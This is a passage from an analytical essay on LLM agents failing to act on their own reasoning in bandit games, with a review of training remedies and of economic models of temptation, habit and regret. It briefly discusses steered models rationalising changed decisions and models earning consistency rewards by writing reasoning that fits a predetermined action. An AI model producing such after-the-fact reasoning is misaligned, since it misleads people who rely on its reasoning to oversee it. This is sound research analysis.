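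Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, linked settling on an answer early to worse reasoning. They repeatedly cut responses short, made the model answer, and measured how often that answer matched the one it gave after its full reasoning. They called a response prematurely confident if this share did not clearly rise as the reasoning went on. On commonsense questions, another language model counted an average of 0.47 logical flaws in prematurely confident responses and 0.17 in the others. On GPQA the relative difference was much smaller, with averages of 2.78 and 2.50.

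The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the model's own reasoning, which would be very close to a knowing-doing gap. But the evidence for this category is doubtful. In the printed example, the model has to choose the idea that a man named James might *not* like. It writes that he would probably favour option D and then chooses option A. Gai and colleagues present this as a contradiction, but if James would favour D, the model was right to rule it out. The judge also counted an average of 2.43 such flaws per response on law questions, although each response has only one final answer.

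### Plan or commentary

Whether a model will act at all can also be predicted before it reasons. Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted from activations at the end of the prompt whether a model would call a tool, with scores above 0.9 on the same scale as before. When they steered the model towards a different decision, it often justified the change in its reasoning. For example, when asked to play a song with only a tool for setting the volume, Qwen3-4B normally declined. After steering, it argued that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

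Early predictability is weaker evidence than the steering, because the prompt often determines the decision. If no suitable tool is available, a probe can predict that the model won't call one, even if the model has not yet made that decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) found a case where the decision does form late, in a model that had to choose whether to intervene or stay silent. A probe could predict the choice almost perfectly from the prompt when reasoning was turned off, but when it was turned on, the activations predicted the choice little better than the text did until close to the end.

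Written reasoning can thus guide the action, merely comment on it, or change from one to the other within a response. Most of the maze decisions fit the last description. How often each occurs depends on the model and the task, so the maze results do not show which description fits Gemma's press of the green button.

Rahn and colleagues took one game with two buttons and sampled 20 continuations after each word of the model's reasoning. At the fourth step, the choice became clearer as the model wrote. At the seventeenth, the reasoning no longer had any effect on the choice. Gemma's printed press came at the twelfth step, between these two, so it is a serious possibility that its reasoning there was commentary on a choice already made.

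The forced-answer method could settle the question for Gemma. If green was the most probable press before the model calculated any values, and stayed so throughout, the calculation never guided the choice. If an untried button became the most probable press once the infinite values were in the text, and green then overtook it, the model formed a plan and then abandoned it, as an explanation based on temptation would also require.

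## What narrows the gap

Researchers can also investigate why a model fails to act on its reasoning by changing one thing and seeing whether the failure goes away. Schmied and colleagues tried the widest range of changes. They trained models on rewards from the button game, forced them to try every button, added a bonus for trying new buttons, varied how much the models could reason, and had them copy an expert. Other researchers have used a program to do the calculation, or rewarded models for acting in line with their own reasoning.

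### Training on the rewards of the game

RL fine-tuning reinforces a model's own responses when they lead to high rewards. Schmied and colleagues applied it to the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by repeating four steps:

1. The model plays 16 games of 50 presses, which a program picks at random from a pool of 512. It writes its reasoning before each press.
2. Each response earns the reward that the button gives, with a penalty of −5 if the harness finds no valid press in it.
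3. The program credits each response with the total reward from that press to the end of the game, and compares this total with a baseline estimated from the sampled games.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that responses with above-baseline totals become more probable and the others less probable. It also limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour.

The third step makes exploration worthwhile, because a press that uncovers a good button gets credit for the rewards that button gives later. The fourth step reinforces the reasoning and the press together, whether or not the press follows from the reasoning.

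The table shows the smallest model's results on games outside the training pool. The middle rows use the artificial histories that repeat one press many times.

| Gemma 2 2B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ten buttons tried | 40% | about 52% |
| Most frequent button chosen, up to 10 repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Greedy button chosen, up to 10 repetitions | about 22% | about 30% |
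| Some other button chosen, up to 10 repetitions | 8% | 35% |
| Most frequent button chosen, all histories | 96% | 67% |
| Tic-tac-toe, average return against a random player | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Tic-tac-toe, average return against a strong search program | −0.95 | 0.0 |

The increase in coverage amounts to about one more button per game, and the trained model still tries fewer buttons than the untrained larger models, which cover 65%. After the first 10,000 of the 30,000 updates, the model tried fewer buttons than before training. Perhaps it first had to learn to return to good buttons, since finding one helps little otherwise.

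Training weakened the habit of repetition much more clearly, but it did not make the model less greedy in these histories. The three kinds of choice add up to 100%, so the share of greedy choices, which the paper doesn't report, must have risen slightly.

Training lowered regret for the smallest model in games with 5, 10 and 20 buttons. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the paper's main text says that training lowered regret, but an appendix says that the untrained model did better in the same comparison. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 steps were too few for the extra exploration to help.

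The tic-tac-toe result is large but hard to connect to the gap. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so a return of 0.15 means wins exceeded losses by 15 percentage points. The paper incorrectly describes this as winning 15% of games. Nobody recorded what the model knew about its moves before or after training, so it may have learned to play better without narrowing the gap. The trained model also depended on a list of legal moves in the prompt. Without that list, its return against the random player was only 0.45.

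A film-recommendation task tests the question more directly, because its prompt describes each user's tastes in numbers. Untrained models did little better than random choice, while the trained 2-billion-parameter model did about as well as a version of UCB designed for such tasks. The model learned to use information that was already in the prompt, though before training it may have been unable to interpret the numbers.

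### Whether anyone measured the gap again

Schmied and colleagues state that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They ran the UCB test only on the untrained 27-billion-parameter model. The models they trained were the two smaller ones, which they had left out of that test because both struggled with the calculation. If a trained model tries more buttons, it may be following its plans more often, or its reasoning may be producing plans with more exploration. In the second case, its knowledge has improved, but it follows its plans no more often than before.

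*PaperGuide* compares Qwen 2.5-7B before and after training it to answer questions about scientific papers. The model first learns from synthetic examples to write a draft plan and then carry it out with tool calls. RL fine-tuning follows, with separate rewards for the plan and the solution. A plan gets no reward unless the final answer is right, and its score then depends on how confidently the model wrote it. This encourages confident plans that lead to right answers, but no part of the reward compares the tool calls with the plan.

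The table gives the results of the three-armed bandit probe as shares of all steps.

| | Qwen 2.5-7B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Reasoning correct, right arm chosen | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Reasoning correct, wrong arm chosen | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Right arm chosen, as a share of steps with correct reasoning | 41.6% | 50.3% |

*PaperGuide* interprets the last row as a reduction in the gap, although the model knew the right arm and chose another about as often as before. The improvement comes entirely from additional steps where both the reasoning and the choice were right.

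The low rate of correct reasoning limits the result further. Random guessing among three arms would be right a third of the time, and both models were right less than half as often. Many responses may have contained no values that the scoring program could read, or the models may have misunderstood the task. Either way, some of the "correct" cases could be lucky guesses, which give a model no knowledge to act on. The comparison also leaves out more than 80% of the steps and includes different steps for each model. Finally, the probe did not include a model that had only copied the examples, so the improvement may not come from RL fine-tuning at all.

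The full method reduced the agent's tool calls on its actual task by 31.3% compared with ordinary training on examples, while accuracy rose slightly. The agent may have needed fewer calls because it followed its plan instead of repeating the same search, or because its plans were better.

Some evidence also suggests that training is not a general fix, because it can lower average regret while the gap remains. *When Greedy Wins* trained models on bandits, by imitation and by reward, and found that they kept their advantage in games six times as long as the training games. But lower regret came with a stronger bias towards exploitation, and a trained agent often miscalculated UCB values and then did not follow its own calculations.

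### Forcing exploration and rewarding it

Forcing the model to try every button at the start of a game was the most effective mechanism that Schmied and colleagues tested, and it requires no change to the model. When they combined it with training, they inserted a stock explanation that the button was untried and worth exploring before each forced press, so that the model could learn from these steps.

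The resulting drop in regret does not show that the models became better at acting on their reasoning. A greedy error is possible only while a button remains untried, so forcing the model to try every button first removes every step at which the gap could appear, whatever its cause. Like commitment, this removes the option of repeating a button early on, although here the researchers imposed the restriction without a request from the model.

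The exploration bonus changes the model's reward but still lets the model choose which button to press. During training, the smallest model received an extra reward of 1 whenever it pressed a button for the first time in a game. Its coverage rose to 70%, compared with 50% after training without the bonus, and its regret also fell.

The average reward of an untried button is 0, so the bonus raises the expected value of pressing it to 1. Suppose a player has pressed seven buttons once each, in the setting where the noise is as large as the typical difference between buttons. By a rough calculation, the best-looking of the seven has an expected true average of about 0.96, so even a player who cared only about the next reward would do slightly better by trying an eighth. This assumes that the bonus kept its full size when the researchers rescaled the game's rewards, which the paper does not specify.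 The bonus may therefore have made exploration the greedy choice, without teaching the model to give up a reward now for a better one later.

Higher coverage also doesn't prove that the model checked which buttons were missing. The bonus could have replaced one habit with another by teaching the model to open each game with a fixed sequence of colours. Without reasoning, the Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters followed such a sequence, always trying five of the ten buttons before settling on one.

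Random exploration helped much less. Schmied and colleagues replaced an average of one press in ten with a random one and reported only minor benefits. With ten buttons, any neglected button then has about a 40% chance of being pressed at random at least once in 50 steps. Many of those presses come late in the game, leaving little time to use what they reveal.

The paper also tested self-correction, in which the model is shown its first response and asked to correct it, and the harness uses the second. This would be a natural remedy for slips, since the text would contain both the infinite values and the press that contradicts them. The paper reports that its mechanisms had mixed effects on coverage and identifies only forced trial and the bonus as large improvements. It didn't combine self-correction with the UCB test, where a slip would be easiest to recognise.

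### More reasoning, or an expert to copy

Schmied and colleagues found that giving the smallest model more room to reason improved its performance, which suggests that written reasoning influences the press. They trained the model with limits of 16, 64, 256 and 512 tokens per response. With 16 or 64, it did about as badly as without reasoning. The penalty for missing answers taught it to fit some reasoning and a press into the limit, but reasoning that short did not help. Doubling the standard limit from 256 to 512 brought its performance up to that of the trained 9-billion-parameter model, and its responses grew longer during training.

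Training also worked poorly without reasoning. A model trained to press buttons without reasoning barely matched an untrained model that reasoned. One likely explanation is that training can only reinforce responses the model already sometimes produces. Without reasoning, the Gemma models tried about a quarter of the buttons, so there were few exploratory presses to reinforce.

A longer token limit is not enough by itself, though. The UCB test allowed 2,048 tokens, and the untrained 27-billion-parameter model still pressed the greedy button after most of its correct calculations. The benefit of a longer limit during training may come from reinforcing useful reasoning rather than from the length itself.

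Models trained to imitate a UCB program had about the same regret as the program. The program played 32,000 games, which provided 1.6 million examples of what to press in a given situation. This was true whether the examples contained only the presses or also the calculation behind each press, written out as text.

A model trained on the version without reasoning can explore almost as well as UCB while writing only the name of a button. This suggests that the model can play this game well through a habit of trying new buttons, without having to act on written reasoning. Imitation can teach this habit directly because the examples show the right press every time, whereas reward training can reinforce the right press only after the model produces it.

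In the version with reasoning, the expert's text spells out what to do when buttons remain untried: "We have not yet selected all actions. Therefore, we select the next one." The reader doesn't have to compare infinity with other numbers. Gemma's response lacked such a line, and it gave the untried buttons infinite values but then drew the wrong conclusion from them. If this error was typical, examples that spell out the conclusion might fix the step that failed, but the researchers did not run the UCB test on the imitating models either.

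### Handing over the calculation

Van Duijn and colleagues recommend running a model's code in an interpreter but give no measurement of how much this narrows the gap. They report that a 2023 method of this kind solved 72% of a set of school mathematics problems and outperformed much larger models of the time. In those problems, however, the interpreter's output is the answer, whereas an agent still has to choose an action after the calculation.

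*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li et al., 2026) tested the two stages separately. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated colleagues, one correct 60% of the time and the other 40%. The standard prompt included each colleague's record and a note that one with few attempts might be underexplored. In a second condition, the prompt also contained the UCB formula, and the model had to calculate the scores itself. In a third, a calculator supplied the scores and the model only had to choose.

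| Who calculates and who chooses | Runs that ended stuck on the worse colleague | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses from the record | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Model calculates UCB scores and chooses | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Calculator supplies UCB scores, model chooses | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB program does both | 0.0% | 9.8 |

A run counts as stuck if the model chose the worse colleague in most of the last ten rounds. If there were 30 runs per condition, as in the main experiment, the first three percentages correspond to 15, 7 and 0 runs. Once the scores were correct, the model followed them almost perfectly, so its remaining failures with the formula must have come mainly from the calculation, as Choi and colleagues also conclude.

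Of the remedies, this one separates execution from action most cleanly, but it doesn't cover the situation in which Gemma failed. With only two options, a player has tried both after two rounds, and infinite scores no longer matter. Gemma repeatedly had to choose between a familiar button and several unfamiliar ones. Finished scores are also easier to use than their components. When Nie and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash both terms of the UCB value for every arm, it still had to add them up, and it kept choosing badly.

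The result also makes the finding from the *PaperGuide* probe more surprising. That probe supplied scores too, apparently to the same Qwen model, but the model identified the best of three arms in only 13.7% of cases. A model that can reliably pick the larger of two scores should not do so much worse than chance with three. The difference suggests that much of the low figure is due to the wording of the task or the extraction of the answers rather than a lack of knowledge.

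### Rewarding agreement

Training on game rewards makes a model's actions match its reasoning more closely only if a closer match happens to increase the reward. Several methods from 2026 reward the match directly. *CORA* (2026) attributes mismatches between reasoning and answers in models that process images to training that rewards only the final answer. It adds a second model that judges whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and uses that judgment as an extra reward.

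*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses keywords to check whether a phone agent's action matches its reasoning. A response scores low if the reasoning says to type but the agent taps instead. *MetaRAG* (2026) estimates whether a model believes it has enough information to answer a question. It gives credit for answering when the model is confident it has enough and for searching when the model is confident it doesn't. It gives no credit for either when the model is unsure.

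A model can earn such a reward without learning to follow its reasoning, by writing reasoning that suits the action it was going to take anyway. Gemma's printed response would pass a simple keyword check, since it named green as the highest button and then pressed green. To catch the error, a judge would have to compare the button pressed with the calculated values.

*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, bypasses the link between knowing and acting by having a program decide which tasks a model hands over. Models with better-than-chance knowledge of their weak subjects failed to act on it in 56.2% of cases in those subjects, and showing them this information was not enough to change their behaviour. The program cut the failure rate by 76%. In one comparison of 16 models, failures in weak subjects fell to zero, but the program handed over 48.4% of the tasks.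 The zero is nearly automatic, because the program hands over whole subjects and leaves the model no weak-subject tasks to fail.

### What the remedies suggest about the cause

Forced trial and external routing help because they take a decision away from the model. They would help whether the model was tempted, careless or following a habit, so their success is weak evidence for any one of these causes. The calculator is more informative. With it, the Qwen model's choices became sound as soon as its scores did, which points to faulty execution. That diagnosis fits Gemma 2 27B poorly, because the model usually ranked the right button first without help, and telling it outright that infinite values come first changed little.

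The bonus and imitation results are both consistent with a habit that training can replace. Both methods changed the model's weights over thousands of updates, and the behaviour learned by imitation did not need any reasoning. But the bonus raised the immediate reward for exploring, so its result is also consistent with an agent that weighs rewards and overvalues immediate ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to remove the bonus after training and see whether the model keeps exploring, as it would if exploring had become a habit.

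## Models of temptation, habit and error

The same action can come from temptation or from a mistake, so economists study an earlier decision, in which the agent chooses what options it will have later. An agent that expects to be tempted has a reason to exclude the tempting option. But agents that never feel tempted can want fewer options for several other reasons.

The man who plans at breakfast to have a salad for lunch, but may order a burger instead, can illustrate all the models. In the morning he values the salad (e) at 10 and the burger (g) at 6. One restaurant serves only the salad, another only the burger, and a third both. Economists write these menus as {e}, {g} and {e,g}. If the man always orders the dish he values most, {e,g} is worth 10 to him, the same as {e}. The models differ in what makes {e,g} worth more or less than 10.

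### Wanting more options

In 1979 the economist David Kreps described an agent that prefers larger menus. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, says Kreps had in mind someone who is unsure of his future tastes when he picks a menu but knows them when he picks from it. Suppose the man will value the salad at 12 on four days out of five and at 2 on the fifth, when he doesn't feel like it, so its average value is still 10. At the restaurant with both dishes, he can order the burger on the fifth day and get 6 instead of 2. That menu, {e,g}, is therefore worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8.

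Under Kreps's monotonicity rule, a menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains. An agent that would pay to remove an option breaks this rule.

### A later self with other preferences

Robert Strotz had proposed a reason for breaking it in 1955. In his model, the person who picks the menu and the person who later picks from it have different preferences, as if they were two selves. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, write the value of a menu A as

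V(A) = max u(x), taken over those options x in A that v ranks highest.

Here u is the morning ranking and v is the lunchtime ranking. The lunchtime self chooses the option that is highest in v, and the morning self judges that choice by u. If the man prefers the burger at lunchtime, {e,g} is worth 6 to him in the morning, the same as {g}. He would give up as much as 4 units of value to eat at the salad-only restaurant.

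In this model, {e,g} is worth 6 whether the man slightly or strongly prefers the burger at lunchtime. If he finds the two dishes equally attractive, he orders the salad by assumption, and the value jumps to 10. Dekel and Lipman find this jump implausible and show that uncertainty about the later preference can smooth it out.

Researchers can look for a change of ranking by asking people to make the same choice twice. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, had workers divide 360 small counting tasks between two consecutive Wednesdays. They chose on the Monday before the first Wednesday, and again on that Wednesday, when the work was about to start. When the second choice was certain to count, workers on average gave future effort 0.58 times the weight of effort that day. In a comparison group, where each choice had a 10% chance of counting, the figure was 1.01, which is no sign of a change. Reddinger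 also cites a pooled estimate of 0.90 to 0.99 from earlier studies with real work, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

Random mistakes would push some workers towards more work that day and others towards less. A consistent shift towards less work is therefore better evidence of a changed ranking than any single reversal, which could also happen because a worker found the day busier than expected.

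### Temptation that the agent can resist

Strotz's agent never resists. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allow resistance but give it a cost. They value a menu A as

U(A) = max [ u(x) + v(x) ] − max v(y),

where both maxima run over all the options in A. U(A) is what the menu is worth to the agent beforehand. The function u is the commitment ranking, which gives the value of an option when it is the only one available. The function v is the temptation ranking, which measures how strongly an option pulls at the moment of choice. The letter x stands for the option the agent takes, and y for the most tempting option on the menu, which may or may not be the same one.

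The agent picks the option x with the highest sum u(x) + v(x). The cost of self-control is max v(y) − v(x), the difference between the pull of the most tempting option and the pull of x. It is zero if he picks the most tempting option.

In the example, let v(e) = 0. The table works through {e,g} for a weaker and a stronger pull of the burger.

| | v(g) = 3 | v(g) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| u + v for the salad | 10 | 10 |
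| u + v for the burger | 9 | 11 |
| What he orders | salad | burger |
| Subtract the strongest pull | 3 | 5 |
| Value of {e,g} | 7 | 6 |

With the weaker pull, the menus {e}, {e,g} and {g} are worth 10, 7 and 6. The man orders the salad, but resisting the burger lowers his utility by 3. With the stronger pull, resisting would lower it by 5 and the salad would add only 4, so he gives in, and {e,g} is worth 6. He switches at v(g) = 4, where the utility lost by resisting equals the difference in utility between the dishes.

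In the second case he values the menus exactly as Strotz's agent does, but Gul and Pesendorfer interpret the behaviour differently. Their agent has one set of preferences throughout, which already accounts for the effort of resisting. Removing the burger therefore makes him better off, whereas in Strotz's model it benefits the morning self at the expense of the lunchtime self.

The formula rests on an axiom called set betweenness. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, and A ∪ B for the menu that combines their options. Then

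if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

Set betweenness requires the combined menu to be no better than the better of the two menus and no worse than the worse one. An agent without temptation always values the combined menu as highly as the better one, because he can ignore the added options. The tempted man may value it less, and his values of 10 for {e}, 7 for {e, g} and 6 for {g} satisfy the axiom. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent's ranking of menus fits their formula exactly when it satisfies set betweenness and three more standard conditions. The ranking must be complete and consistent, it must not jump when menus change slightly, and mixing two menus with the same third menu in equal proportions must not reverse their order.

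Set betweenness also implies that only the most tempting option matters. If the third restaurant adds a pizza that is as tempting as the burger, with v = 3, the menu is still worth 7. But resisting two dishes may be harder than resisting one. If resisting each dish lowered the menu's value by 3, the menu with all three dishes would be worth 4, less than the salad with either the burger or the pizza alone. This would violate the axiom, so an agent that violates set betweenness may still be tempted. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases and leave them out to stay close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the axiom is too restrictive.

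### Slips that give the same ranking

Suppose the burger doesn't tempt the man, but he orders it by mistake half the time. The menu {e,g} is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. He ranks {e} above {e,g} and {e,g} above {g}, just like the man who is tempted and resists. If he makes the mistake three quarters of the time, the two men also assign the same values to these menus, 10, 7 and 6. Both would pay to eat at the salad-only restaurant, one to avoid the effort of resisting and the other to avoid a mistake, so wanting fewer options does not prove temptation.

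Dekel and Lipman prove a general result of this kind about an agent who indulges at random. He resembles Strotz's agent but doesn't know in advance how strong the temptation will be. At lunchtime he follows the ranking v + t × u, where v is the temptation, u is the morning ranking, and t is drawn at random between 0 and 1. When t is near 0 he follows the temptation almost entirely, and the morning ranking gets more weight as t rises.

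With v(g) = 3, the salad scores 10t and the burger 3 + 6t. He orders the salad only if t is above 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time. The menu is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, the same as it is worth to the man who always resists. With v(g) = 5, he would order the salad only if t were above 1.25, so he always orders the burger and the menu is worth 6, again the same for both men. Dekel and Lipman show that the two agents agree on every menu.

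Their random agent feels a pull, so his lapses are not slips in the ordinary sense. But his valuation of a menu depends only on how often he ends up with each option, so a man who misreads the menu as often as this agent gives in values {e,g} the same.

Researchers can distinguish the agents by what they later order. The man who resists has salad every day, and the random one has a burger three days out of four. Dekel and Lipman show that researchers need both kinds of evidence, since choices from menus don't generally identify the model on their own either. If two men both order salad every day and one of them would still pay to keep the burger off the menu, lapses cannot explain why, but the effort of resisting can.

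The models also assign different values to a menu with a dull option. Suppose the restaurant replaces the burger with plain rice, which the man values at 6 and which does not tempt him, so v is 0. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the menu of salad and rice is worth 10, because there is nothing to resist. The same menu is worth 8 to a man who picks the wrong line half the time. A wish to remove tempting options but not dull ones is therefore much better evidence of temptation than a wish for short menus. It doesn't rule out every kind of error, however, because some errors favour a particular option.

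### Mistakes that a cue sets off

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, model errors that push behavior in a particular direction. They assume that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that past use sensitizes a person to cues that trigger it, such as a place or smell associated with the drug, and that addicts understand and manage this sensitivity. An earlier version, Bernheim and Rangel (2002), *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, proposes that cues lead the brain to represent the decision incompletely but don't change the person's underlying preferences.

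The model measures how far an addiction has progressed in numbered states. Using the drug moves the person up one state, and abstaining moves him down one, except at the ends of the scale. In the appendix, Bernheim and Rangel value a decision to abstain, for a person who has not gone into rehabilitation, as

u + p × b + δ × [ (1 − p) × V(next state down) + p × V(next state up) ].

Here u is the immediate value of his way of life, b is the immediate benefit of using, and V is the value of the future from a given state. The factor δ is below 1, so the future has less weight than the present. The most important term is p, the probability that he uses the drug even though he decided to abstain. It depends on his way of life, since avoiding cues lowers it. The expression has no term for the effort of resisting, because he doesn't resist when a cue takes hold and has nothing to resist otherwise.

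*From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) describes drug use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by cues. *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), an outline of their 2004 paper, adds that a person in the "hot" mode uses the drug regardless of his preferences, and that wanting a drug is not the same as liking it. Cue-triggered use has a strong pull, as temptation does, but it doesn't require the person to rank the options differently.

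Suppose the smell of the grill makes the man order a burger on half of all days. Then {e,g} is worth 8, the same as for a man who slips at random. Unlike that man, he can improve his lunch without changing the menu, by sitting far from the grill. If this cuts the lapses to one day in ten, {e,g} is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has no term for where he sits, because temptation in it depends only on which options are available.

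### Regret and blame

Agents can also dislike extra options without ever choosing badly. Sarver models a person who has to choose before he knows how much he will like each option, and who suffers afterwards if another would have been better. If he chooses p from menu A, and u now stands for the tastes he turns out to have, his regret is

R = K × [ max u(q) − u(p) ],

where q runs over all the options in A and K measures how strongly he feels regret.

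If the man who values the salad at 12 on most days and at 2 on one day in five has to order in advance, he orders the salad, because it is better on average. On the bad day the burger would have been better by 4, so his expected regret is 0.2 × 4K = 0.8K, and the menu {e,g} is worth 10 − 0.8K, which is 7 when K = 3.75. He then values the three menus the same as the man who resists temptation, and both order salad every day. In this example, we therefore can't tell the two men apart even if we observe both their menu choices and their later choices.

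The regret and temptation models do differ when regret is very strong. With K = 6, {e,g} is worth 5.2, which is less than the 6 he gets from the burger-only restaurant. He prefers a menu with only the dish he likes less to a menu with both, which set betweenness rules out. Sarver stresses another difference. Regret can change which menu a person wants but never what he picks from it, while temptation can change both.

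Fear of blame works in a similar way. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a physician who could add an experimental treatment to two established ones. After a favourable test result it would be her best choice, and having it available raises the average benefit to patients from 6 to 6.5. But it also does extremely well for some patients, so anyone looking back can more easily fault her for not using it. If K is the intensity of this scrutiny, she values having all three treatments at 6.5 − 3.5K and having only the established two at 6 − 2K. When K is above one third, she prefers not to have the new treatment available, although she would have used it sensibly.

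### Agents that do not foresee the lapse

All these agents predict their own behaviour correctly. A naive agent does not, so he can be tempted and still see no reason to commit. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control*, study consumers who believe they will choose by their considered ranking alone, but whose choices also depend on the cost of resisting temptation. If the man is naive and v(g) = 5, he expects to order the salad and values {e,g} at 10. He would therefore pay nothing for the salad-only restaurant, but at lunch he orders the burger and gets 6.

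A seller can profit from this. Suppose the values in the example are amounts of money and the cost of resisting is the difference in pull between the dishes. In this model, a dish's price reduces both its value and its pull. The restaurant has customers commit in the morning to buying one of its dishes, and offers the salad at 10 and the burger at 10.50. The man accepts because he expects to buy the salad for what it is worth to him. At lunchtime, buying the burger leaves him 4.50 worse off, since it is worth only 6. The salad is worth its price, but resisting the burger now costs him 4.50 as well. The restaurant offers the salad only to get him to commit, and a discount of one cent on the burger is then enough to make him choose the burger.

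Naivety therefore limits what researchers can conclude when people don't ask for commitment. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, applies the menu test to a gap between what people say and do. People say they value their privacy, then disclose personal data for very little. They may be tempted by the immediate reward, or uncertain about what will happen to the data. Cofone reasoned that tempted people should want to bind themselves in advance, while uncertain people should want to keep their options open. In an online experiment that put a price on both, participants favoured flexibility, and he concludes that uncertainty is the main cause. This conclusion depends on people foreseeing their lapses, since someone who is tempted but naive has no reason to pay for precommitment.

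The same applies to errors and habits. A man who doesn't know that he often misreads menus will also value {e,g} at 10. An agent's wish for commitment is evidence that it expects to be worse off with the option available. The lack of such a wish doesn't show that the option is harmless, because the agent may simply not expect the harm.

### Testing for habit

Testing for habit by making a reward worthless requires no menus and no foresight. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues developed this method, the outcome-devaluation test, in experiments with rats around 1980. It has three stages:

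1. A rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, for example by following it with an injection that causes nausea.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses.

The lever delivers no food in the last stage, so the rat can't learn there that pressing now brings something unpleasant. It must rely on what it already knows about the lever and, separately, about the food. If it presses much less than a rat whose food kept its value, it was pressing to get the food, and if it presses just as much, it was pressing out of habit. Rats with little training tended to press less, while rats with long training often went on pressing.

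Suppose food poisoning puts the man at lunch off burgers, so that u(g) and v(g) both fall to 0. If temptation made him order them, he stops, and the value of the menu {e,g} rises from 6 to 10 because he no longer has anything to resist. If a habit makes him say "burger" at that counter half the time, he keeps saying it, and the menu's value falls from 8 to 5 because half his lunches are now worth nothing.

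The test can mislead if the devaluation is incomplete. A person can know that a food will make him ill and still crave it. If u(g) fell to 0 but v(g) stayed at 12, the man would keep ordering burgers out of temptation, and the result would look like habit. Experimenters therefore also offer the animal the food freely, and if it refuses to eat, they conclude that the food no longer tempts it.

Persistence also does not distinguish habit from random error. A man who misreads the menu half the time will misread it just as often after the food poisoning, unless he takes more care when more is at stake. Habitual errors, unlike random ones, favour the practised response and become more common with practice.

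The table shows each model's predictions for the man at lunch, assuming he foresees his own behaviour. If he does not, every agent that lapses will treat {e} and {e,g} as equally good. The fourth column assumes that the burger loses both its value and its appeal. Only the regret model describes how the agent looks back on his choice, so most of the last column is inferred from how each model explains the act.

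| Model | Value of {e,g}, where {e} is worth 10 | Later choice from {e,g} | If the burger becomes worthless | Judgment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility (Kreps) | 10.8 | whichever dish suits him that day | always orders the salad | content |
| Temptation, resisted (Gul and Pesendorfer) | 7 | salad | still orders the salad, now without effort | right choice, but a tiring one |
| Temptation, not resisted (Gul and Pesendorfer) | 6 | burger | switches to the salad | wishes the burger had not been available |
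| Later self (Strotz) | 6 | burger | switches to the salad | good by the lunchtime ranking, bad by the morning one |
| Cue-triggered mistake (Bernheim and Rangel) | 8, or more with fewer cues | burger when the cue takes hold | still orders the burger when the cue takes hold | a mistake, once the cue has passed |
| Random slip | 8 | salad or burger by chance | slips as often as before | a mistake, which he would correct at once if he could |
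| Habit | 8 | burger on the days the habit takes over | keeps ordering the burger until he learns otherwise | a mistake, if he notices it |
| Regret (Sarver) | 7 | salad | still orders the salad, with nothing to regret | sometimes wishes he had ordered the burger |

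## Whether the gap has the structure of temptation

The man at lunch chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish at noon, so an observer can compare the two choices. Gemma made only the later kind of choice when it pressed green instead of an untried button. To tell whether it gave in to temptation, researchers would have to answer four questions:

- Did the model itself rank the planned action higher beforehand, or did it only compute what the prompt prescribed?
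- Did an opposite ranking operate at the moment of choice?
- Would the model remove the tempting option if it foresaw this?
- Does resisting the option cost it anything?

### The case for temptation

A greedy press goes to a button that has already given a reward, as we would expect if the model were tempted. In one history that Schmied et al. use as an illustration, blue had given a reward of 1 three times, green had given 0, red had given 2, and seven buttons were untried. They report that Gemma models of all three sizes gave too much probability to buttons that had already given rewards. Choi et al. found a similar tendency in models that had to delegate questions to one of two colleagues over 50 rounds. The models usually sent nearly all the questions to the same colleague, which Choi et al. attributed to overreaction to noisy early results.

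The pull also seems to persist after the correct rule is explained. A man who orders the burger because he misread the menu will change his order once someone points to the right line, but he may not if he craves it. Telling Gemma outright that infinite values come first changed little, although the researchers give no figures for those runs.

Finally, the models did better when they had to try every button first, just as Strotz's agent does better, by his morning ranking, when the burger is off the menu. Given this greediness, Schmied and colleagues suggest that developers of tool-using agents may need to limit the range of tools at first.

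These observations fit temptation, but they also fit a model that follows the rule "choose whichever option has given the best rewards so far". Such a model would pursue rewards, might ignore contrary instructions and would benefit from forced exploration. It would not be tempted, because it never ranked exploring above choosing that option. Evidence for temptation therefore has to show a conflict between two rankings.

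### Whose ranking it was

In the bandit experiment, the ranking of the untried buttons came from the prompt, which told Gemma to use the UCB rule. Without that instruction, it typically tried only six or seven of the ten buttons. Its calculations show that it could work out which button the rule ranked highest, but not that it preferred that button.

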